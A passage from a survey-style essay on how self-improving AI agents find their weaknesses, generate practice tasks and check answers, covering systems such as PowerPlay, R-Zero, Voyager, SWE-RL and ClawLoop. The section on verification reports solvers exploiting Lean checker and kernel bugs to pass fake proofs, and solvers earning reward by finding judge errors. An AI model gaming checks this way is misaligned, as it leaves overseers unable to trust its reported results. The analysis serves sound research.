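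DeepSeek was also one of the five models that wrote tasks, so it was the only one that wrote tasks for itself. It had the highest share of tasks at a suitable difficulty, 25.0%, but the lowest score, 0.097, because only 5 of those 12 tasks were free of disqualifying defects. Luo and colleagues attribute this to DeepSeek staying too close to the original tasks. The benchmark involves no training, so it does not test whether practising even the good tasks would remove the weakness.

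### Writing probe tasks

ACuRL has no tasks at the beginning, so Xue and colleagues added a round that only measures, which they call Iteration 0. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The agent explores the program freely. It then looks through documents, slides or emails that the researchers collected from the web, without changing anything.
2. GPT-5 uses the recordings to write a set of basic tasks that cover the program's most common actions.
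3. The agent attempts each task eight times, and an automatic judge scores the attempts. These tasks never enter training.
4. GPT-5 uses the success rates to write the first training tasks. If the agent succeeded more than 70% of the time, it writes harder versions. Between 30% and 70%, it writes tasks that use the same skills in other situations. Below 30%, it breaks the task into simpler ones.
5. The agent trains for 75 steps and attempts the current tasks again, and GPT-5 writes the next set from the results. There are three rounds of training, each with 256 tasks.

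Choosing useful training tasks depends on knowing the agent's weaknesses, and finding those weaknesses requires tasks. The measurement round can get around this circular problem because its tasks don't have to be at the right difficulty for training. If an agent fails a task eight times out of eight, it learns nothing from those attempts in group-scored training, but the result still helps locate its weak points.

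The team tested two agents in six programs. This table shows the percentage of benchmark tasks that each agent completed in a program before training and after three rounds of practice in that program:

| Program | Test tasks | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 107 | 31.1 → 40.7 | 27.0 → 39.2 |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 107 | 6.5 → 9.0 | 15.3 → 24.2 |
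| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 83 | 15.7 → 22.5 | 18.9 → 30.1 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 35.5 → 57.8 | 51.1 → 80.0 |
| KAlgebra (mathematics) | 31 | 10.8 → 28.0 | 9.7 → 26.9 |
| Celestia (astronomy) | 33 | 17.2 → 24.2 | 10.1 → 18.2 |

Every score rose, by between 2.5 and 28.9 points. The largest gain was on the Thunderbird test, which has 15 tasks, so 28.9 points is only about four more tasks completed.

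In Impress, diagnosis appears to account for a little under half of UI-TARS's gain. The agent improved from 31.1 to 36.4 when GPT-5 wrote tasks without seeing any success rates, and to 40.7 when GPT-5 could see them. The difference appeared after one round, when the agent with undirected tasks scored 29.8, slightly below its starting score, and the agent whose tasks came from the measurement round scored 34.2. Xue and colleagues ran this comparison with one agent in one program.

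GPT-5, an outside model, interpreted the results. UI-TARS couldn't have replaced it because it doesn't follow instructions well enough to write valid tasks, but Qwen3-VL-8B, which is much smaller than GPT-5, could. After one round in Impress, the score was 29.5 with Qwen writing the tasks and 30.8 with GPT-5. So an agent might be able to do this part itself without being especially capable, although one round in one program is limited evidence.

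A probe can only find a weakness in something its writer thought to test. If the agent never opens a certain menu while exploring, there will probably be no probe for it. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, tried to get much wider coverage by having a model keep inventing new kinds of task. In their main experiment, GPT-4o both wrote and attempted the tasks. It started from trivial examples, such as repeating a greeting. Each time, it saw a sample of earlier tasks, wrote a different one with code to score it, and discarded the new task if it was too similar to its nearest neighbours. Where no single answer was correct, GPT-4o also acted as judge.

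In 5,000 tries, GPT-4o produced 1,330 tasks that passed this filter, at about ten cents each. Some exposed failures that a person might not have thought to look for. For example, GPT-4o made mistakes on three arithmetic operations in sequence, yet it solved a logic riddle with 17 clues. About a fifth of its new proposals were still passing the filter at the end, so there were more such tasks to find.

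The scoring was less reliable than the tasks. People judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and the automatic scores agreed with theirs fairly well (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). But the automatic judge passed wrong answers more often than it failed right ones, and agreement was worst on very difficult tasks. Both problems make weaknesses harder to find, because a lenient judge records weaknesses as strengths and many weaknesses are likely to be in the hardest tasks.

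Small models can be far worse at judging their own attempts. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3.5-9B, which succeeded at a command-line task once in 32 attempts but marked 31 of them as successes. An agent that relied on those scores would stop practising the task.

A good diagnosis of one model may also be of limited use for another. When Zhang and colleagues trained each of four image generators on prompts written for the others, it always did worse on average than with prompts written for it. Repeating the diagnosis as a generator improved mattered less, adding about one point to the average for the one generator on which they tested this.

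### Asking the agent what it can't do

The easiest method is to describe a task to the agent and ask how likely it is to succeed. This requires no attempts or scoring, but current models greatly overestimate their chances. Suvarna and colleagues asked three models for estimates on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points. The other two models, each with 9 billion parameters, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

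A Brier score measures the error in such predictions as the average of (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. On the easier set of tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 and the two small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, so the small models would have done better by always predicting 50%.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the same bias: some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Surprisingly, estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review of the finished work, though the difference wasn't always significant. Predictions were closest to the real success rates when the agent was asked to look for bugs, so an agent trying to find its weaknesses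 will probably learn more by asking what is wrong with its work than by asking whether it succeeded.

For diagnosis, though, it may be enough for an agent to rank tasks correctly. If it predicts 95% for the tasks it can do and 75% for those it can't, the numbers are wrong but the order is still useful. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found that all the models tested were overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although among Claude models they tended to be.

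*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measures how well a 7B agent's confidence predicts its success at tasks in a simulated household. The score is the chance that the agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Between different tasks, the agent's confidence in its first few steps scored about 0.83. Between attempts at the same task, its confidence at the first step scored at most 0.53. The agent had some idea which tasks were hard for it, but couldn't tell at the outset which attempts at them would fail. Knowing which tasks are hard is the more useful of the two for choosing what to practise.

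An agent could therefore use its own estimates to decide which probes to run first, but skipping the tasks it rates itself likely to solve would be risky, because it would miss weaknesses like the task that Qwen never solved despite an estimate of 88%. Barkan found that after failures earlier in the same session, some models became less overconfident and made better decisions about which tasks to take on, while others didn't. At a cold start, the agent has no such failures to learn from until it has attempted some probe tasks.

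## Where the first tasks come from

Unlike a probe, a practice task must be one the agent can't do yet but could learn. Finding such a task is harder when nobody has written any. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) gives the cleanest theoretical answer, which is to search for a task and a way to solve it at the same time.

### The simplest task the solver can't do

PowerPlay starts with a solver, which can be any program or neural network, and an empty list of tasks. It then runs candidate programs, each of which has a limited time to do three things:

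1. invent a task, together with a procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeds
2. modify the solver
3. show that the modified solver can do the new task and everything on the list, and that the old solver can't do the new task

When a candidate manages all three, its task joins the list, the modified solver replaces the old one, and the search begins again. One search produces the weakness, the task and the standard for judging it, so none of them has to exist beforehand. Schmidhuber's companion paper, *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (2012), adds a practical reason to let the system choose, which is that human teachers generally don't know which tasks a network can't yet solve.

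"Simplest" means quickest to find and check. Each candidate program has a probability, for example 1/2^L for a program L bits long, and receives that share of the current time limit. With a limit of 1,024 steps, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps, a 10-bit program gets one, and an 11-bit program gets none. If no candidate works, the limit doubles, the old candidates run again for twice as long, and the 11-bit programs get their first step. The time covers all three jobs, so a task that is easy to solve but slow to check can be passed over for one that is quick to solve and check.

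Schmidhuber points out that searching for a task and its solver together may be much easier than searching for a solver for one fixed task, even though there are far more possibilities, because the system can pick a task with an easy solution. At first, a trivial task such as copying the input to the output would qualify. Once the solver can copy any input, copying no longer counts as new, and the system has to find a different task. Doing an old task with less time or memory also counts as a new task.

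The check on old skills may well take the most time. Running the modified solver on every earlier task takes longer as the list of tasks grows. A faster method is to record which parts of the solver each task uses and retest only the tasks that depend on the changed parts. The system could also freeze every part already in use and give each new task a new part of its own. This makes the check trivial, and new parts can still call on old ones, but the solver can never handle a new task with its existing code alone. In a changing environment, the system can't repeat an old task under the same conditions, so it has to replay the recorded inputs and confirm that the solver still responds with the same actions.

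Even when the check takes little compute, the search is practical only for small steps. Its running time is at most a constant multiple of the time the best program takes, but that constant is one divided by the program's probability, or about a quadrillion for a 50-bit program. Reusing earlier code can shorten the programs that the search has to find. Schmidhuber still expects new tasks to become harder to find, because learning each one must leave a growing list of skills intact. The method is also greedy, so a large supply of easy tasks could delay the hard ones.

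In *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) tested the system on a small neural network that moved a window over a photograph of Lugano. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the system set itself 340 tasks. The network learned a new sequence of movements in 67 of them and compressed what it already knew in the other 273. Learning a new skill changed an average of 2.9 of the network's 1,120 connections, presumably because small changes left fewer old tasks to retest.

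It is unclear what these skills were good for, because the goal of each task was for the network to stop in a particular internal state that had no meaning outside the network. In a simpler experiment with points in a square, the system could make a new task by demanding the opposite of whatever label the network currently gave a point. This guarantees a task the solver can't do, but gives no reason to want it done. Srivastava and colleagues did not test whether this practice helped with tasks set by people, and Schmidhuber accepts that it could even slow them down.

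A language model can replace most of this blind search because it already has some ability to identify sensible tasks. The practical systems below all rely on this ability and differ mainly in the material they give the model to work from.

### From the model's own knowledge

A model that proposes its own tasks needs at least a prompt. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes two copies of a base model, a proposer and a solver, and prompts the proposer to write competition-style mathematics problems. The proposer gets no documents and no environment. Unlike Absolute Zero, R-Zero has no Python executor to compute the answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

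The two copies take turns training. While the solver stays fixed, the proposer learns to write problems that the solver answers inconsistently, and is penalized for problems that resemble each other. The proposer then writes a pool of about 8,000 problems, and the solver attempts each one ten times. The solver trains only on the problems where three to seven of the ten answers agree. After three rounds, a 4B Qwen model had gained 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.5 on general reasoning, although performance declined in later rounds.

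People supplied the base model, the subject, the voting rule and the tests. The gain in general reasoning is the more interesting of the two because the model practised only mathematics. No information enters the cycle after pretraining, so this practice can make a model better at using what it knows but can't correct a mistake that most of the ten attempts share.

### From exploring an environment

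An agent can learn things from its environment that it didn't learn in pretraining. In Voyager, an early example (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 looked at a Minecraft character's inventory, its surroundings and the tasks it had completed or failed, and proposed the next task. GPT-4 then wrote a program for the task, revised it when the game returned errors, and saved it in a library if the task passed a separate completion check. In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents. The choice of the next task evidently mattered a great deal, since Voyager found 93% fewer items when the order of tasks was random.

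The prompt gives GPT-4 the goal of discovering as many different things as possible and becoming the best Minecraft player in the world. The published code sets the first task, mining one wood log, and GPT-4 chooses the tasks after that.

*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a more elaborate version of this idea to desktop software. The weights stay fixed, and what the agent learns goes into files of procedures, scripts and lessons from failures. A proposer sets practice tasks, and an actor attempts them by writing programs. A verifier then inspects the computer's state without seeing the actor's reasoning or memory.

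The proposer first explores broadly, setting up to four tasks at a time in different directions, all starting from the same copy of the memory. When the verifier has judged every attempt, the actors update the shared memory one after another, and the proposer uses the results to plan the next batch. After about eight tasks, a deep stage begins, in which the agent works on one task at a time. It attempts the task it will eventually face, records what it learned, and tries again after any further exercises the proposer sets.

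One of the broad exercises prepared the agent to book train seats. The agent had to watch a changing seat map and pick the first pair of free seats that met a rule. It misread the map at first because columns containing "FREE" were about twice as wide as the others and moved whenever availability changed. It learned to locate the columns afresh each time, then saved the method. A model could hardly have known how the columns behaved without using the page.

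On 82 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop tasks, exploration raised the average score with partial credit from 72.0 to 79.0, and four more tasks were fully correct. On 67 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, the average rose from 83.8 to 84.8, and one more task was fully correct. Only 41 of the OSWorld scores and 19 of the others come from runs with exploration. The rest are the original scores, so the average gain on the 41 explored OSWorld tasks is about 14 points. Some of that gain may be luck, because Zhu and colleagues chose at least some of these tasks for having scored below full marks, and such tasks would tend to score higher on a second attempt anyway.

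They also compared the two stages on four tasks, picked because exploration helped with them. The average was 74.5 with both stages, 65.5 with only the broad stage and 56.5 with only the deep stage. On two of the four tasks, deep exploration alone did worse than no exploration. It seems that an agent can go too deep too early, although the deep-only runs were also limited to two practice exercises.

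RSIAgent's proposer sees the target task throughout, and the broad stage consists of exercises related to that task, whereas ACuRL starts by exploring without a goal. A person has already set RSIAgent's goal, and the agent works out the steps towards it. It can still practise the wrong things. In some form-filling tasks, the actor had saved a rule that treated a marker for missing data as a valid answer. The proposer set exercises on processing documents and resolving conflicting information, but none on obtaining a missing fact, so the bad rule stayed in memory.

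### From documents and code

Documents can supply both information the model may not have and the answers to questions about it. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer reads a passage from a large collection of texts and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The solver, which is the same model, has to answer without seeing the passage. Hiding the passage makes the question a real test, and taking the answer from the passage avoids the need for a vote. Across several models, the average gains were 8.9 points in mathematics and 9.8 in general reasoning.

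Humans contribute much more here than in R-Zero, since people wrote the texts, but nobody had to turn them into exercises. I expect the weak point to be the step from passage to question. A question can be ambiguous to anyone who hasn't just read the passage, and the passage itself may be wrong.

A neater way to get a task with a known solution is to break working software. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) give an agent a code repository and everything needed to run the code. In one role, the agent works out how to run the tests, introduces a bug, and weakens the tests that would reveal it. In the other, it has to repair the code, with the original tests as the specification. Failed repairs can become new, more complicated bugs.

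The trained agent gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. It consistently outscored a version trained on human data, even though its practice tasks, unlike the benchmarks, did not describe problems in ordinary language. The method needs working code to damage. The agent also learns repair more directly than design, and the bugs a model creates may differ from those people make.

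### From the agent's own unfinished attempts

Once an agent has one task, its attempts at that task can become new tasks. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach, 2025) calls its version Exploratory Iteration. Suppose a model writes a program for a machine-learning competition and the program crashes. The new task is to improve on that program, given the original instructions and the error message. The result can be the starting point for another task, and so on.

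The system keeps a limited stock of these starting points. At each step, it either draws one from the stock or returns to an original task. It is more likely to draw starting points where the model's attempts had mixed results. The reward for an improvement is the gain divided by the largest gain possible. If an attempt scored 0.6 out of 1 and the next scores 0.8, the reward is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. An attempt that lowers the score earns a reward of zero.

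Each training task asks for only one improvement, but a chain of tasks can grow as long as the stock allows. Jiang and colleagues found that the trained models could keep improving their answers to new tasks in mathematics, tool use and machine learning for more steps than they had typically practised. The method can start from a single task, so it greatly reduces the need for human tasks but does not remove it. In the experiments, people supplied 1,280 mathematics problems, 100 tool-use tasks and three machine-learning competitions, and the scoring for all of them.

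A model's attempts at one task tend to be similar, and reinforcement learning makes them more so. The system therefore sometimes prompts the model for a solution substantially different from the last one, and it can also give extra weight to unusual attempts. Variety seems to help with more than coverage, since one 7B model couldn't learn a competition about requests for free pizza when it trained on that alone, but could when it also trained on two other competitions.

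This source is unlikely to help an agent in the dead zone, where every attempt scores zero, so the system cannot rank one failed attempt above another.

### From skills broken into concrete tasks

An agent can also start with a list of skills and construct a task for each. It may write an impossible task or give the wrong answer, so *ClawLoop* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) requires a working solution before a task can enter training. The agent, a 27B Qwen model, works with files and a command line, and constructs tasks in two ways.

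The first starts from a catalogue of general capabilities, such as reconciling two sets of records, and applies them to unusual subjects like beekeeping inventories or amateur radio logs. The model writes a program that generates the files and calculates the answer from them, rather than writing the data or the answer directly. It also has to state any convention that a solver couldn't infer, such as how to round, because otherwise a solver could do everything right and still fail.

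The second starts from a professional field with its own software tools and a database. The system analyzes the code to find which tools share inputs, outputs or database tables, and the model groups related tools into skills. The system then draws an abstract plan for a task, with features such as branches or recovery from an error, and fills it in with steps that those skills can perform. The instructions describe the goal but not the procedure. Tests check only the final state of the database, so any correct method passes.

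Each task then goes through several checks:

- The model's reference solution has to pass the task's own tests.
- The tests have to fail if nobody has done any work.
- The instructions must not reveal the answer.
- The current agent attempts the task eight times and has to succeed between one and five times.

In each of three rounds, ClawLoop's model produced 1,024 candidate tasks. About 89% passed the automatic checks, but only 672, 469 and 567 also had suitable success rates. The trial attempts used to measure those rates took 984 of the 2,375 GPU hours in a round, more than the training did. PowerPlay also spent much of its computation on showing that a task is new and solvable, but unlike PowerPlay, ClawLoop doesn't retest old skills before accepting an update.

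Yang and colleagues compared the result with ClawGym, an earlier method that relies on stronger models to write tasks and demonstrate solutions:

| Benchmark | Before training | ClawGym | ClawLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 46.3 | 52.6 | 57.2 |
| Claw-Eval-Live | 69.3 | 74.6 | 76.9 |
| ClawGym-Bench | 67.6 | 61.9 | 68.4 |

ClawLoop did better on all three without a stronger model, although its gain on ClawGym-Bench was under a point. Using only one of the two ways of constructing tasks gave lower scores on every benchmark. Scores on two of the benchmarks stopped rising after about three rounds. ClawLoop's tasks also helped 4B and 9B models more than ClawGym's did, but this comparison is less controlled because the models were trained with reinforcement learning on one set and by imitating successful attempts on the other.

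Much of the human contribution is in the catalogue, the fields and the rules for making tasks harder. If a capability isn't in the catalogue and no available tool exercises it, the agent probably won't practise it. A reference solution shows that the tests can be passed, but the tests may still not match the instructions, because the same model wrote the instructions, tests and solution and could have misunderstood the task in the same way each time.

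### When a person gives only a task's name

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs only an instruction like "fine-tune Llama 3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge". ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 does the rest. As in AutoTrainess, the agent improves a separate, smaller model.

The agent first decides what kind of task it has and searches the web for data. If the instruction names a known benchmark, it downloads that benchmark's data. If no public data exists, a stronger model writes some examples. The agent also looks up published results to estimate what score is realistic.

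Before any training, the agent sets aside an evaluation set, which it never trains on. For a classification task, this set contains ordinary examples, examples that should receive no label, and pairs that are easy to confuse. For tasks such as writing code or answering questions, it contains ordinary examples, ill-posed prompts, and difficult cases. The agent then builds the training data and tries at least two training set-ups at a time. It reworks the data if the score is below 0.80, adjusts the training settings if the score is between 0.80 and 0.95, and adds a few examples for each remaining kind of mistake if the score is higher. It undoes any change that lowers the score. The default target is 0.96, but the agent can lower the target if it decides the small model has reached its limit.

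The results on eight benchmarks were as follows. ROUGE-2 measures how many pairs of adjacent words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Benchmark | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | Llama 3.2 3B | Accuracy | 5.3% | 72.6% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Llama 3.2 3B | Accuracy | about 8% | 43.7% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Llama 3.2 3B | Accuracy | about 0% | 48.6% |
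| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3 8B | Accuracy | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen3 8B | Problems solved | 71.3% | 92.7% |
| XSum (news summaries) | Qwen3 8B | ROUGE-2 | 6.9 | 17.9 |
| SAMSum (dialogue summaries) | Qwen3 8B | ROUGE-2 | 13.4 | 25.4 |
| SMS Spam (classification) | GLiNER2 | F1 | 0.159 | 0.997 |

Some of these gains are less dramatic than they look. The Llama model hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and on ARC-Challenge it often continued the text instead of choosing an answer. Learning the format raised its score from 5.3% to 61.3%. Over 4 to 13 rounds, the agent also chose between versions using the same evaluation set that produced the final scores, so those scores are probably somewhat inflated.

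Part of the improvement comes from stronger models. For science and mathematics, the agent tended to have DeepSeek-R1 write out reasoning for the small model to imitate. On ARC-Challenge, training on written reasoning reached 68.6%, and combining R1's reasoning with additional data reached 72.6%. Atreja and colleagues report that R1's reasoning worked better there than GPT-4.1's. But a stronger model's output didn't always help. For HumanEval, the agent trained on 374 problems from another programming benchmark, and adding GPT-4.1's solutions lowered the score.

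The name of a benchmark also gives an agent more help than it appears to. People have already chosen the questions, written the answers and decided what counts as correct, and the agent can use the name to find all this. The design includes the harder case, in which there is a description but no public data, but all eight results are for established benchmarks.

### What each source needs and adds

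| Source of tasks | What it needs | New information | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over all tasks (PowerPlay) | A solver, a space of possible tasks and a lot of computation | Whatever the environment returns, if there is one | The search takes too long, or finds tasks that nobody needs |
| The model's own knowledge | A capable base model and a subject | None | Shared mistakes and repetitive tasks |
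| Exploring an environment | An environment that is safe to explore and preferably easy to reset | How that environment actually behaves | The agent misses a feature or saves a wrong lesson |
| Documents | A large and reasonably accurate collection | Facts and answers from the texts | The question is unclear without the passage |
| Code repositories | Working code that the agent can run | The results of running and testing real software | The bugs are unlike those that people make |
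| Unfinished attempts | At least one task and a way to score it | Feedback on each new attempt | The attempts are all alike, or all score zero |
| Skills with reference solutions | A list of skills or a set of tools | The results of running generated files and tools | Skills missing from the list, or tests that don't match the instructions |
| The name of a task | Existing data, or a stronger model | Human examples and a stronger model's reasoning | No suitable data exists, or the agent fits its own evaluation too closely |

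An agent left alone with Celestia could combine several of these. It could explore the menus, read the manual, and guess from general knowledge that people use such a program to find planets and follow eclipses. Its first failed attempt to find an eclipse would then give it something to improve. But it would still be guessing what people want from the program, whereas in the other systems a person had indicated what was wanted by supplying a subject, a target task, a catalogue or a benchmark. PowerPlay had no such guidance in its first experiments, and it spent eight hours learning to move a window around a photograph of Lugano.

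## Checking answers when there is no answer key

Self-improving agents check their answers in different ways. Absolute Zero runs Python, for example, while R-Zero takes a vote among the solver's attempts. Chen and colleagues rank the available checks by reliability and find that systems with stronger checks have generally improved more, though they describe this as a pattern in the papers they read, not a measured law.

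| Check | What it can certify | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | That a proof establishes a precisely stated theorem | The theorem is misstated, or the checker has a bug |
| Running a program or its tests | That the program gave these outputs for these inputs | The tests miss an error, or the output changes from run to run |
| Judge (a trained reward model or a prompted language model) | Nothing for certain, only that the judge rates the work highly | The judge prefers long answers or its own style, or shares the solver's mistakes |
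| The model's own confidence or agreement | That the model gives this answer consistently | The model is consistently wrong |

The stronger checks also cover fewer tasks, since few of the things people want from an agent can take the form of a theorem.

### Proof checkers

Lean is a language for writing mathematics in such detail that a program called the kernel can check every step of a proof. The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one somebody meant to prove. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total. Their automatic tools flagged 4,833 possible defects, some in several copies of the same problem. The tools also proved 398 of these defects, for example by finding a counterexample to the theorem.

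Some of the mistakes are hard to see. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula that looks right can mean something else. In one problem, the assumptions contradicted each other, which made the proof trivial because anything follows from a contradiction. A theorem like that is worthless as practice, even for an agent that writes its own theorems and may have no intended meaning to get wrong.

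Solvers also find gaps in the checking. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on a bug in a Lean command. The command reported success although the kernel had not checked the result in the normal way. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists nine kinds of fake proof that Lean compiled without errors. The team responded by comparing the structure of each submitted proof with the original problem.

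The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. The disproof, produced with AI assistance, exploited a kernel bug that Lean's developers fixed within an hour of receiving a report, according to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The release notes from Lean (2026) advise people who might receive malicious proofs to keep a second, independent checker up to date as well. In September, Lean (2026) closed three more ways to prove a false statement, all found by an OpenAI researcher using the company's internal models. The independent checker had also accepted one of these false proofs.

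These bugs require deliberately constructed input, so they give little reason to doubt proofs that people write in the ordinary way. They give more reason to doubt proofs from a solver in training, because it is rewarded for anything that passes the check.

### Tests and judges

Running a program shows what it does with one input. Tests cover several inputs, but a program that passes them all may still fail on another. Even a single output can be unreliable as an answer. For example, Python may print the elements of a set in a different order each time a program starts, so a solver could predict one valid order and be marked wrong because the stored answer has another.

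Judges can assess almost anything, including essays and conversations. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language-model judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, but favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions, and their own writing. Such judges may be good enough for comparing two finished models, but their errors are more of a problem in training, because the solver can earn rewards by finding cases the judge gets wrong. Chen and colleagues also cite a study in which a model's true quality rose at first, then fell, as it trained against a learned judge.

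### When a model can judge its own answers

A model can also act as its own judge. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much this helps with a quantity they call the generation–verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

Here f is the solver, g is the judge, and J is the average score of the answers. "Reweighted" means that answers the judge rates higher count for more. In the simplest case, the judge accepts or rejects each answer, and the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. When a model checks its own answers, f and g are the same model.

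Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers right. When it judges those answers, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, leaving 32 right and 18 wrong. The accepted answers are 64% accurate, 24 points higher than the full set, so training on them should help. If the model instead accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, 20 right and 30 wrong would remain. Accuracy would still be 40%, and the model would be training on an arbitrary sample of its own output.

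A judge can raise the share of correct answers even if it is less accurate than the solver, as long as it passes right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Suppose a model solves 90% of its problems and judges both right and wrong answers correctly 80% of the time. Of the answers it passes, 97% are correct. The common summary that judging has to be more reliable than solving is therefore only roughly right.

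Many models don't manage even that. Song and colleagues had a range of models answer each question 128 times and then judge their own answers. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every method of judging. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for all four sizes of Qwen2, presumably because recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

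The result for small Sudoku puzzles is more surprising, since checking a finished grid should be much easier than filling one in. Qwen2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, with a gap of 17 points, but the 7B version had no gap. So a model can be unable to check answers even when checking is easy in theory.

The benefit also ran out quickly. When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of answering, judging and training, the gap fell to almost nothing within two or three rounds. The models also became less likely to find a right answer in many attempts, perhaps because they had been rejecting correct but unusual answers.

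Asking a model to keep revising one answer is a looser form of self-checking. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three small commercial models revise their own answers ten times, in 144 sequences covering arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half the sequences the model worked alone, and in the other half it received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a fact.

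Without the check, the models changed less and less. The average difference between successive versions fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh, on a scale where 0 means identical text. Accuracy in arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly, so the models weren't settling on better answers. With the check, successive versions differed 28% more just after it than just before.

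The 28% measures how much the text changed, and a model can rewrite a great deal without becoming more accurate. It therefore doesn't establish Chen and colleagues' conclusion that one outside check gets a stalled model to make progress again. The prompts also barred the models from adding new information except at the check, which alone could make later versions more alike. The experiment does show that small models can keep polishing an answer for many rounds without correcting it.

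### Rewarding agreement

When a model can't judge an answer by reading it, it can answer the same question many times and check whether the answers match. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) treats voting, or taking the most common answer, as another way to get a positive gap between verification and generation. Voting works as long as the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

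A self-consistency reward turns this into a training signal. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, use this version, in which a₁ to aₙ are the n attempts at one question:

R(aᵢ) = (1/n) Σⱼ 1[κ(aⱼ) = κ(aᵢ)]

The function κ puts each answer in a standard form, and 1[...] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The reward for an attempt is therefore the share of all attempts, including that one, that gave the same answer, and it can be computed without knowing the true answer.

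The earlier program, which adds up the even numbers in a list, returns 6 for 1, 2, 3, 4. Suppose a model overlooks the word "even" in ten of sixteen attempts and answers 10, but answers 6 in the other six. Each wrong attempt gets a reward of 10/16, or 0.625, and each right one gets 6/16, or 0.375. Under GRPO, the wrong attempts have an advantage of about +0.77 and the right ones about −1.29, so the update makes the model more likely to answer 10.

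If this continues until all sixteen attempts answer 10, every attempt gets a reward of 1 but accuracy is 0. The advantages are then all zero, so training on this question does nothing to correct the mistake. In the model's own records, the question looks the same as one the model has mastered.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a closely related reward, which gives 1 for the most common answer and 0 for any other, leads to this result in general. If the most common answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1, whether it is right or wrong. In the idealised version, each update multiplies the odds of that answer by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2, the answer's probability rises from 60% to 75%, then 86%, then 92%.

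In experiments by He et al., a 1.7B Qwen model trained on majority votes at first kept up with one trained on true answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The team tried five rewards based on agreement or confidence, with many settings, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. The most stable set-up lasted about 1,000 steps. Some rewards failed in their own way. For example, one based on the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, because every extra word lowers that probability.

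The early success came even though many of the votes were wrong from the start. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue that it makes little sense to consider questions one at a time, because a training step adds up the changes from all the questions in a batch and applies the total to the same weights. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

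Wrong votes do serious damage when they push the model's updates in the same direction. If each right-or-wrong label flips at random with probability ε, the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to (1 − 2ε) times its normal size, or 40% when 30% of the labels are flipped. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that random flips at this rate preserved the direction, but flipping the same share of labels according to answer length did not. Errors mostly cancel out when a model forgets "even" in one program and drops a minus sign in another, but they add up when it ignores every condition in every program.

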